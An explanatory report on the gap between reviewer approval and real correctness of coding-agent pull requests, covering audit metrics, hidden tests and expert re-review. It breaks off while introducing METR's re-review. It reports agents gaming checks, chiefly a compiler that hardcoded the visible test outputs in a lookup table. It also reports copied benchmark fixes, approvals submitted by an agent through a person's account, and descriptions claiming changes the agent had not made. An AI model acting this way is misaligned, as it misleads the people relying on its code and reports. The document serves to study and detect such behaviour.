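# Measuring the gap between reviewer approval and actual correctness of agent-written code

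## What approval rates and correctness rates each measure

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and submits code changes with little step-by-step human direction. It usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change that a reviewer approves or rejects before anyone merges it into a project's main code. Teams and many researchers tend to treat approval as a sign that the code is correct. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* that studies commonly judge coding agents by merge and rejection outcomes alone.

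An approval rate measures how often reviewers accept an agent's changes, while a correctness rate measures how often the changes work. Reviewers sometimes misjudge whether a change works, and an approval rate alone cannot show how often this happens. It also cannot show whether an agent is learning to win approval without writing correct code.

### From task to merge

The process starts with a task, often an "issue" (a written bug report or feature request). In one example from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from the code-hosting site GitHub, someone assigned an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent. The agent wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented on it, and the agent responded with another commit (a saved set of edits) and a reply.

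Many projects also run automated checks on every pull request, such as building the code, running a test suite and looking for formatting errors. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests, 71.5% of which were merged, and found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. Passing these checks is real but limited evidence of correctness. The agent can often run the same tests itself and revise the code until they pass, so a pass shows only that the change satisfies tests the agent could see.

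In principle, review follows the checks. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed 29,585 agent pull requests event by event. In its model, a pull request is created, enters review, goes into revision and back to review if the reviewer asks for changes, and ends either merged or closed without a merge. The route depended heavily on the tool. About 90% of Copilot's pull requests entered review, against roughly half of those from the agents Devin and Cursor, while 76.5% of those from OpenAI's tools reached their outcome with no recorded review phase. Some of this difference comes from the projects. A project can switch on branch protection, a setting that blocks merges into chosen branches until a reviewer has approved and the checks have passed, but many projects leave it off or let administrators bypass it. GitHub also prevents its Copilot agent from approving or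 merging its own pull request, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it either, according to the documentation collected in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026).

Reviewers' decisions can also affect how the agent behaves. Approvals are plentiful and take no extra work to collect, so a company that trains a coding agent could use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely to recur. The agent would then be rewarded for approved code whether or not the code was correct. It could earn more approvals by writing better code, but also by writing code whose faults reviewers tend to overlook, for instance because it comes with a confident description or with new tests that pass but check very little. A team that never trains a model can apply similar pressure by comparing two versions of an agent and keeping the one with more merges. This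 pressure can lead to approval gaming, which is an agent's learned tendency to make wrong work more likely to win approval, whether or not anyone intended it. The existence of the incentive does not prove that a given agent has responded to it, and an approval rate alone is not enough to prove it either.

### Merged, approved, examined

A merge puts a change into the main code. An approval is a reviewer's decision to accept the change, and an examination means that a person looked at it closely enough to have had some chance of finding a fault. A change can be merged without being approved, or approved without being examined. People easily confuse these events because one web page handles all three. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) lists integration, review and accountability among the separate jobs that a pull request does.

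A merge does not imply that a person approved the code. Chung and Hassan found 54 merges by an automated account. In 33 of them, a human had completed a review beforehand, so the software only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the logs did not show whether a human had set up a rule in advance or no human had made the decision.

An approval under a person's name may not reflect a decision by that person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of a financial-technology startup where agents worked through employees' accounts. Of 263 merges into the main code, 71 rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead. The records don't show whether anyone looked at those 71 changes, so Manji does not conclude that nobody did.

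Even when a person does approve a change, they may have examined very little of it. Chung and Hassan point out that a thirty-second "looks good to me" is identical to a thorough review in the event logs. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request in which Devin claimed to have cut a function's running time from about six seconds to about 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a tighter time limit for the new test, another approved, and the pull request was merged 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. Nobody in the discussion reported re-running the measurement. The claim may well have been true, but the approval adds almost nothing to the evidence for it.

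The most widely cited figure for how often agent code goes unreviewed comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). Of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev data that belong to the more popular projects, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review by a human or a machine. Later papers, such as *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), sometimes restate this as the share without human review, but that share is higher. Another 7,625 pull requests were reviewed only by other AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human participation.

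The 61.4% includes pull requests that nobody merged, and Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read or approved it. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of agent code that enters projects unseen. Human participation was also about as low for pull requests written by humans. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'.

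The data also end in August 2025, and practice has changed since then. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged pull requests in 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. The 12% figure is the better one to quote for merged code.

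Much of the review of agent pull requests came from the developer who had set the agent to work. Averaged across projects over the whole period, that developer was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only human for 21.5% of human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues consider it defensible to treat the developer either as a reviewer of the agent's work, which makes independent review more common than it was for human code, or as an author using a tool, which makes it much rarer. Review may also be getting shallower even as its coverage grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code rose while human review comments per line of code fell.

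An auditor needs to put merges that no person approved in a separate group. Defects in that group are evidence about the agent and the project's rules, but not about how well reviewers judge code, because no reviewer judged those merges.

### What "correct" can mean

Calling a change correct can mean that it meets the written request, that it does what the requester intended (which the request may express badly), or that it leaves everything else in the program working as before. A change can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose someone asks for a customer list "sorted by name", and the agent puts all names in capitals before all names in lower case. The list meets the written request, but few people would want that order. If a billing script relied on the old order, the change has also broken that script.

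Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged changes in which an agent claimed to have made a program faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Since 18 and 14 add up to more than 30, at least two changes delivered the claimed improvement and also altered behaviour. A single column headed "correct" would have hidden this overlap. The sample is small, and someone still has to judge each altered behaviour, since it is not always a fault.

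Here, a change is defective if it does not do what was asked or breaks something else, whatever its style. An auditor has to decide beforehand how much unwritten intent counts as part of "what was asked". It also helps to record separately whether the change meets the written request, whether it meets the intent, and whether it has side effects. Otherwise two auditors may report different defect rates only because they define "defective" differently.

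Style and maintainability (how easily other people can later understand and change the code) need a separate score. They matter because poor code costs money for years, but a function with badly chosen names can still return the right answer every time. Counting bad names as defects would make the few serious failures hard to find among many complaints about taste. Separate scores also help when approval gaming is a concern, because neat presentation could itself persuade reviewers to approve code. If neatness also raised the correctness score, the audit would have the same bias as the reviewers and could not detect it.

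### Three rates from one table

This report uses one invented example throughout. A coding agent submits 12,000 changes. Human reviewers approve 10,000, and the team merges exactly those. Of the 12,000 submitted changes, 230 are seriously defective. Because the example is invented, we can specify which changes are defective.

| Invented example | Defective | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 69 | 9,931 | 10,000 |
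| Rejected | 161 | 1,839 | 2,000 |
| Total | 230 | 11,770 | 12,000 |

The approval rate is 10,000 out of 12,000, or 83.3%. The correctness rate is 11,770 out of 12,000, or 98.1%. Subtracting the correctness rate from the approval rate is a poor way to measure the gap between approval and correctness, because it misses the 69 defective changes that were in the main code. The result is about minus 15 percentage points, which suggests that reviewers are strict and reject far more changes than they need to.

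Subtracting the correctness rate from the approval rate fails because wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections offset each other. Both totals include the correct changes that were approved, so the subtraction leaves the 69 defective changes that were approved minus the 1,839 correct changes that were rejected, or minus 1,770 out of 12,000. If reviewers in the invented example instead approved all 230 defective changes and rejected 230 correct ones, the approval and correctness rates would both be 98.1% and the gap would be zero, even though review had not stopped a single defect.

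Three other rates keep the errors apart:

- The miss rate is the share of defective changes that reviewers approve: 69 of 230, or 30%.
- The escaped-defect rate is the share of approved changes that are defective: 69 of 10,000, or 0.69%.
- The false-rejection rate is the share of correct changes that reviewers reject: 1,839 of 11,770, or 15.6%.

The miss rate and the escaped-defect rate both count the same 69 changes but divide by different totals, so the miss rate looks alarming and the escaped-defect rate negligible. The escaped-defect rate matters most to people who depend on the merged code, while the miss rate is needed to judge whether review works. In the example, 98.1% of all submitted changes are correct, compared with 99.3% of approved ones. Approval therefore adds a little confidence, but most of the confidence that an approved change deserves comes from the agent usually being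 right.

The escaped-defect rate equals the miss rate times the share of submitted changes that are defective, divided by the approval rate. With the invented figures, 0.30 × 0.0192 ÷ 0.833 gives 0.0069. The escaped-defect rate can stay nearly the same even when the agent's and the reviewers' error rates both change. If the agent submitted twice as many defective changes (460) and reviewers missed half as large a share of them (15%), 69 would again get through, and with the same false-rejection rate the escaped-defect rate would be 0.70%.

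The false-rejection rate gets less attention, but without it a fall in approvals is easy to misread. In the example, only 161 of the 2,000 rejected changes are defective. Real rejections are also a poor sign of defects, though not necessarily as poor. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand and could attribute only 126 (35.7%) to a clear failure by the agent. Another 110 failed for workflow reasons, such as duplicated or superseded work, and 117 had no visible reason. Ehsani and colleagues sorted 562 unmerged agent pull requests and found that incorrect implementation was the main reason for only 19, though 99 more had failed the automated checks. The largest group, 228, had closed without meaningful human attention. Many of these were not strictly false rejections, because no reviewer decided against them, and some may have had defects that nobody noticed.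 An auditor who counts every unmerged change as a reviewer's verdict will get the false-rejection rate wrong, and probably the miss rate too.

In practice, the review log gives only the totals for approved and rejected changes. To divide each row into defective and correct changes, an auditor needs a reference standard, which is the best available procedure for judging whether a change is correct. Four measurements can fill in parts of the table. Hidden tests are automated tests that neither the agent could see when writing the change nor the reviewer when approving it. Blinded expert re-review is a second, independent review of sampled changes by experts who do not know who or what wrote them or how the first review ended. Either method can estimate the escaped-defect rate from approved changes alone, and all three rates if rejected changes are included. Seeded bugs are known defects that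 an auditor plants in code to see whether reviewers catch them. They estimate only the miss rate, because the auditor decides how many defects there are to find. Reverts and follow-up fixes are later changes that undo a merged change or correct a defect it introduced. They usually underestimate the escaped-defect rate, since some defects are never discovered, and they cannot be used to estimate the other two rates because rejected changes never enter the main code.

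## Testing approved code with tests the agent never saw

Hidden tests are the most direct way to find defective changes that reviewers approved. An auditor writes the tests after approval and runs them on a sample of the approved code. The share of sampled changes with a confirmed failure usually understates the escaped-defect rate, because no set of tests checks everything.

### From a sample to a verdict

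The auditor first draws a random sample of approved changes. Tests cannot check some of them, such as documentation edits, and the auditor should report those as untested instead of counting them as passes.

Someone then uses the original request to write tests for each sampled change, without reading the agent's code. A tester who reads the code first may pick up the agent's misunderstanding of the request and write tests that the faulty code passes. This can also happen when one AI model writes both the code and the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, warns that a newly generated test can rest on the same reading of the issue that produced the broken patch.

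The auditor needs two kinds of tests. A fail-to-pass test fails before the change and passes once the project does what was requested. A pass-to-pass test, or regression test, passes both before and after the change, so it checks that the change has not broken something that used to work. A change must pass every test of both kinds.

Before relying on the tests, the auditor runs them on a known-good solution and on the old code. The solution must pass every test, and the old code must fail every fail-to-pass test. Any test that doesn't meet these conditions is faulty. Benchmarks can use the fix that a human developer merged as the known-good solution. An ordinary audit has no such fix, so an engineer has to write one from the request, which is probably the most expensive step. A second good solution, written differently, is worth having because it exposes tests that fit only the first.

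The tests then run in a clean copy of the project, made up of the version the agent started from, the approved change and the hidden tests. The agent may have edited test files, so the grader for *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding model, discards the agent's edits to any file that the hidden tests also touch. Hidden tests can also leak to the agent. In the first run of an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the tests for earlier requests stayed in the project, and two models scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher than when those tests were hidden. For the main run, the researchers saved the agent's files before adding any hidden test and graded a throwaway copy.

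Finally, someone examines every failure by hand. Suppose the auditor in the invented example could test all 10,000 approved changes, and the tests catch 80% of defective changes but wrongly fail 2% of correct ones. The tests would fail 55 of the 69 defective changes and 199 of the 9,931 correct ones. The raw failure rate would be 2.5%, more than three times the true defect rate of 0.69%, and only about one failure in five would be a real defect. Examining the 254 failures removes the false alarms, but accounting for the 14 defects the tests missed requires the correction formula in a later section.

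### A page that goes missing

Suppose that one of the 69 approved defective changes in the invented example answers this request: "Split the order list into pages of a given size." Until then, the function `paginate` had returned the whole list as a single page. The agent rewrote it:

```python
def paginate(items, size):
    pages = []
    start = 0
    while start + size < len(items):
        pages.append(items[start:start + size])
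        start += size
    if len(items) % size:
        pages.append(items[start:])
    return pages
```

The pull request included two tests, and the code passes both:

```python
assert paginate([1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7], 3) == [[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6], [7]]
assert paginate([1, 2], 3) == [[1, 2]]
```

With seven items, the loop adds two full pages, and the last `if` adds the leftover item. With six items, the loop adds the first page and then stops, because 3 + 3 is not less than 6. Six divides evenly by three, so the `if` adds nothing either, and items 4 to 6 disappear. The function loses its last page whenever the number of items is an exact multiple of the page size. A tester who works from the request has good reason to try a list that divides evenly:

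```python
assert paginate([1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], 3) == [[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6]]
```

The approved code returns `[[1, 2, 3]]`, so it fails the six-item test. Changing `<` to `<=` in the loop fixes the bug. The six-item test is fail-to-pass because the old function put all six items on one page. The agent's two-item test is pass-to-pass because the old function already handled two items correctly.

### Weak tests and over-strict tests

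A test suite can pass incorrect code because it checks too little, as the agent's two tests do, or fail correct code because it accepts only one implementation. If the request had asked for an error when the page size is zero, a test that checked for the exact message "size must be positive" would fail a correct function with a differently worded message.

Weak tests lower the measured escaped-defect rate by missing defects, and over-strict tests raise it by rejecting correct code. Weak tests are harder to notice in an audit because the defects they miss are recorded as passes, while false alarms appear in the list of failures, where someone can examine them.

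Mutation testing gives a rough measure of how weak a suite is. A tool makes small deliberate changes to a good solution, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered version, or "mutant". The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Here are four mutants of the corrected pagination function:

| Change to the corrected function | Agent's two tests | With the six-item test added |
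|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `<` | all pass | one fails |
| `if len(items) % size` becomes `if True` | all pass | one fails |
| `start += size` becomes `start += 1` | one fails | two fail |
| `items[start:]` becomes `items[start + 1:]` | at least one fails | at least one fails |

The agent's tests score 50%, and the hidden test raises the score to 100%. The first mutant is the same bug the agent submitted.

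A test suite with a perfect mutation score can still miss bugs. The corrected function runs forever if the page size is zero, but mutation testing does not reveal this because it only changes existing code, and the function has no check for a zero page size. A score below 100% does not always mean the tests are weak. Changing `items[start:]` to `items[start:start + size]` does not affect the result, so no test could detect it. Mutation scores also do not penalise tests for being too strict. A suite that required every detail of one implementation would catch nearly every mutant but also reject most other correct solutions.

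### What audits of coding benchmarks found

The best evidence on the quality of hidden tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to resolve real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. Their patches are graded with tests from the pull request that fixed each issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human experts screened for faulty tests and unclear descriptions, and SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks. The patches in the audits below had passed tests but had not gone through human review, so none of the reported rates is an escaped-defect rate.

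*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-tested 877 patches from three tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified, which ran only the test files modified in the original pull request. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) turned out to be wrong. They then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the human fix would give different results, and found such tests for 260 patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the correct behavior in the disputed case. They estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong. This is better read as a low estimate, because it counts none of the undecided cases as errors.

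In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passes on two of its subsets, Verified and Lite. Some passed because the grading script misread the test logs, for instance when one test's output ran over two lines. Others passed because the tests were weak. One issue required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test covered only the case where both had missing data.

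*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest correction. A language model wrote tests that reached lines the original tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, which served as larger and more realistic mutants, and tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Reaching more lines helped little, because a test can run a faulty line without checking what the line produces. It raised the number of tasks where the tests caught a previously passing patch from 190 to 198, while using the wrong patches raised it to 251.

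On the same 11,041 patches, the tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105. The share of wrong patches that an audit finds therefore depends heavily on how thorough its tests are, and a low figure may only mean that those tests were weak too. But the 19.8% may be somewhat high, because some of the new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict at first and the researchers had to repair them by hand. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

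Yu, Cao and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Faulty logic accounted for 47 and incomplete fixes for 35, while only one had an off-by-one error and six mishandled a boundary. Ordinary mutants imitate small slips best, so an ordinary mutation score is probably a poor measure of how well a suite catches an agent's most common mistakes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an incomplete fix in Django, a web framework. The tests checked a text-escaping function on its own but never ran the web-link code that depended on its output, so a patch that broke the links would pass.

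A project may also reject a patch that passes the tests. The evaluation group METR (2026) found this when it showed such patches to maintainers.

Over-strict tests are at least as serious a problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation; one test file imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task had not asked for. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them, although it is often quoted as if it described the whole benchmark. The faulty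 tasks make up about 16% of all 500, and the engineers did not review the 362 tasks outside this sample.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and their verdicts identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict or covered too little, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Low coverage was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's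 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

That 9.4% is much lower than the rate in *SWE-ABS* because the two audits count different things. *SWE-ABS* counts a task if stronger tests caught at least one agent's wrong patch that had previously passed, which happened in about half of the Verified tasks and at a similar rate in 150 Pro tasks. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests were weak enough to make the task unsound. The *SWE-ABS* count is the more relevant warning for an auditor, since a single missed defect matters.

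The claim that tests are too strict is only an opinion until someone shows that they reject good code. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models compare each task's description with its tests. The models flagged the tests as too strict in 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks. In one flagged task, the issue required only that a date field not crash on a huge number, but the test required the exact text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged Verified tests, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed.

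Loosening any test lets more code through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. With those tests loosened, 29% of failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete. The difference between this 29% and the 61% for flagged tests is good evidence that many flagged tests rejected correct work, though some of the 61% are surely wrong too.

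Few studies measure both how often a test suite accepts wrong code and how often it rejects correct code. Datacurve did so by having an AI judge assess patches for 30 Pro tasks, VentureBeat reported. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, which did far better in the same comparison, so the figures need independent confirmation. They are consistent with the other audits' finding that a single suite can be both too weak and too strict.

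### When visible and hidden results differ

An auditor can also compare the pass rates of an agent's code on visible and hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature alone, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. Nearly all the agents got near-perfect scores on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each type of query and the pieces could not work together.

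In the most extreme case, a C compiler written by OpenAI's Codex agent passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. Deliberate tricks like this were rare, and most of the gap between visible and hidden test results came from features that failed when combined or from missed edge cases.

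The gap is smaller for shorter tasks. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible functional and security check failed the hidden checks, depending on the method that produced them.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", but that name is too strong. Their database example involved no attempt to trick the tests, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not evidence of reward hacking on its own. Hidden tests may be harder, so *OWE-Bench* (2026) compares the agents' gap with that of a fixed reference design on the same tests. On one building-design task, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 points of reward, and about half of the excess was associated with building size, which had more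 weight in the hidden set. An auditor can make the same comparison by running a known-good solution through both sets of tests.

### Random inputs and reference programs

Many requests come without a full specification, so nobody can list the right output for every input. A tester can often still state properties that any right output must have, and check them on random inputs. For the pagination function:

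```python
import random

for _ in range(1000):
    items = list(range(random.randint(0, 50)))
    size = random.randint(1, 10)
    pages = paginate(items, size)
    assert sum(pages, []) == items                  # nothing lost or moved
    assert all(len(p) == size for p in pages[:-1])  # all but the last are full
    assert all(0 < len(p) <= size for p in pages)   # none empty or too long
```

About 28% of these random inputs expose the missing page, so the loop will almost certainly fail within its first 20 tries, even if the tester never thought to test exact multiples. The three properties completely determine the right answer here, but in most real code such properties would only narrow it down.

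If a trusted version of the program exists, the tester can instead run both versions on the same inputs and examine every disagreement. The trusted version might be a human-written solution, or the old code for behaviour that the change should have left alone. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared 638 patches to Java programs with the human fixes. The comparison flagged 274 of the 381 patches that previous researchers had labelled wrong. It also flagged 16 of the 257 they had labelled right, of which ten were actually wrong and six were false alarms, some caused by inputs that the program was never meant to receive. Disagreements are harder to settle when the request is vague, as with the 51 undecided patches in the study by Wang and colleagues. An auditor should report "undecided" as a separate result, since counting those cases as either right or wrong could change the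 defect rate more than all the clear cases together.

Random inputs can miss rare special cases that inputs designed for the problem may catch. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared sets of test inputs on faulty solutions to 41 recent programming-contest problems. With 50 inputs per problem, the sets an AI agent designed caught 95.2% of the faulty programs, while the best existing collection caught 80.9%. These percentages rank the sets but do not estimate how many faults either would catch in other code.

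### How hidden tests lose their value

A hidden test is useful because the agent could not have tailored its code to it, but this may no longer be true once the task and its fix are published. SWE-bench's tasks and fixes are public, and when OpenAI probed three leading models, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model mentioned the software release that had introduced it. Agents can also find answers while they work. The Decoder reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories.

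An agent can adapt to a test without reading it, because pass and fail results also carry information. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) checked patches against AI-written tests and then against the benchmark's hidden ones. With one model, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the AI-written tests (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. Wu and colleagues note that after the model revised its patches using the AI-written tests, the figure was 64 of 251 (25.5%). More patches passed the AI-written tests after revision, but passing them was slightly weaker evidence that a patch was correct. Training can widen this gap much further. In one group of ten training runs in *hacktrace* (2026), seven produced models whose code passed the visible tests at least 90% of the time and the full set 1.7% of the time. Models can adapt in the same way to hidden tests that a company uses as a training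 reward.

Using test scores to choose between versions of an agent makes the scores less reliable, even when nobody trains on the tests. Suppose a team runs 20 versions on 200 hidden-test tasks, and each version's true pass rate is 90%. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 94% by luck alone, and the team will report an improvement that does not exist. Selection can also favour worse code. In the *SpecBench* compiler run, the agent had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between versions kept the lookup table instead because its visible score was higher.

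Writing new tests after each approval mostly protects an audit from overfitting, because the agent cannot fit a change to tests that don't exist yet. The protection weakens if the team uses the audit's results to train the agent or choose between versions, since later versions may then become good at the kinds of case the testers usually try. A team that wants to use hidden tests for both auditing and improving the agent needs two sets written by different people, and must not use results from the audit set to train the agent or choose between versions.

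## Having experts review approved code again without knowing its source

Hidden tests don't cover some changes, such as documentation edits and answers to vague requests. Experienced engineers can often judge these, so their verdicts from reviewing the code again without knowing its source can also serve as the reference standard. This standard is imperfect because reviewers can miss defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found, on average, only 57% of the defects in code and design documents.

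### Who reviews and what they see

The experts need to know the programming language and preferably the project. None of them should have previously approved the change or given the agent its task. The sample should mix the agent's approved changes with rejected ones and with changes written by people. If it held only approved agent code, the experts could work out the author and the first verdict even if both were hidden.

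Information about the author can sway reviewers even when the code is identical. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. They rated code lower on quality, readability and security when the label described the author as junior rather than senior. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. Butler and colleagues think this is because nearly all the participants used AI to write code themselves. They cite a study at a Chinese technology company where reviewers who had not adopted AI did mark down colleagues who used it. The AI label in the Microsoft study described a person using AI as a tool, so the result may not extend to code that an agent wrote alone.

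Reviewers can sometimes tell who wrote a change even when the author's name is removed. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, reports a field experiment at Google in which 300 engineers reviewed changes without authors' names and were asked to guess who had written each one. They guessed correctly in 76.6% of ordinary reviews, which mostly take place within a team, but in only 4.6% of reviews that Google assigned at random from a queue of certified reviewers. Experts from outside the team are therefore easier to blind, although they know the code less well. Agents also have recognizable habits, so an expert who can't identify the individual author may still recognize agent code. The auditor can ask experts to guess the source after each verdict and report how often they were right.

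The auditor should also remove the first verdict and its comments. When raters labelled agent pull requests for *VeeReview* (2026), one rater's labels in one category followed the merge outcomes despite the instructions. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), an experiment with 85 developers, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli found that a visible comment about a bug prompted later reviewers to look for the same type of bug, without making them worse at finding other types. That helps an ordinary review, but an audit needs an independent second verdict.

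The agent's description of its own work should also be hidden from the reviewers. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of pull requests, and some descriptions claimed changes the agent had not made. Even accurate explanations may not help much. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-generated assertions, which are statements about how code should behave. Adding plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

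The expert sees only the original request and the code, including its comments, which are part of what the project would merge. If the description contains something the expert might need, such as a stated limitation, the auditor can reveal it after the first verdict and record whether the verdict changes.

### Running the code and settling disagreements

The experts should be able to build the project, run its tests, write new ones and step through the code. They should work in a private copy without the project's later history, since a later revert would give the answer away. They also should not see the results of any hidden tests until they have finished. Otherwise the auditor cannot treat expert review and hidden tests as independent checks on each other.

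How long an expert needs depends on the size and risk of the change, so the auditor should try the procedure on a few changes before setting a time limit. The limit should be generous, because an expert with only a few minutes will probably make the same mistakes as the first reviewer. The pagination function in the previous section is ten lines long and looks plausible, but an expert is much more likely to notice the missing page by running it on lists of several lengths than by reading it once. Recording the time spent on each review lets the auditor check later whether quicker reviews found fewer defects.

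At least two experts should judge each change and submit their verdicts before they talk to each other. The auditor has to choose the rule for combining the verdicts before seeing any of them, because the rule can noticeably change the result. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether 150 automated checks correctly enforced projects' rules. The estimated acceptance rate was 87.2% when averaged over the raters and 83.7% when both had to accept. The 3.5-percentage-point difference is five times the escaped-defect rate in the invented example.

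A sensible rule is to let the two experts exchange evidence and, if they still disagree, have a third expert with no stake in the result decide. In *VeeReview*, one of the researchers helped settle disagreements, so the study kept each rater's original labels as its main reference. Another option is to have three people re-examine every case and reach a consensus, as *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) did for 750 verdicts on patches. This takes more work, but it can catch cases where two experts would have made the same mistake. Cases that stay undecided need a separate count here too.

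### Why a claimed defect needs proof

An expert who reports a defect should supply a failing test. Where a test is impractical, the expert should give a concrete input, the result the code produces and the result the request calls for. "With six items and a page size of three, the function returns only one page" is a better report than "The paging looks wrong at the edges" because anyone can check it by running the function.

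Opinions without such proof are a weak basis for a defect count. Kaufman's programmers were right 74% of the time when an assertion was correct but only 49% of the time when it was incorrect, and they felt about equally confident in both cases. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether reported findings about a program and its specification were valid. All five reached a decision on 18 of the findings, and they were unanimous on only six of those.

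Reviewers agree much more easily when they have something fixed to compare against. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, raters judged whether a check encoded a project's rule by comparing it with the quoted sentence that stated the rule, and they agreed 99.3% of the time. If a dispute is about what the requester wanted, the expert should therefore quote the words that the change fails to satisfy.

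Requiring proof will exclude some real defects. A failure that occurs only when two processes run at the same moment may be nearly impossible to reproduce. The auditor can list such cases separately as suspected defects. Requiring proof removes false claims, but it doesn't reveal defects that no expert noticed.

### METR's re-review of test-passing patches

In March 2026, METR published a re-review of patches for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark described in the previous section. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, covering three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, from five AI models, as well as 47 "golden patches", the human-written fixes that the projects had merged.

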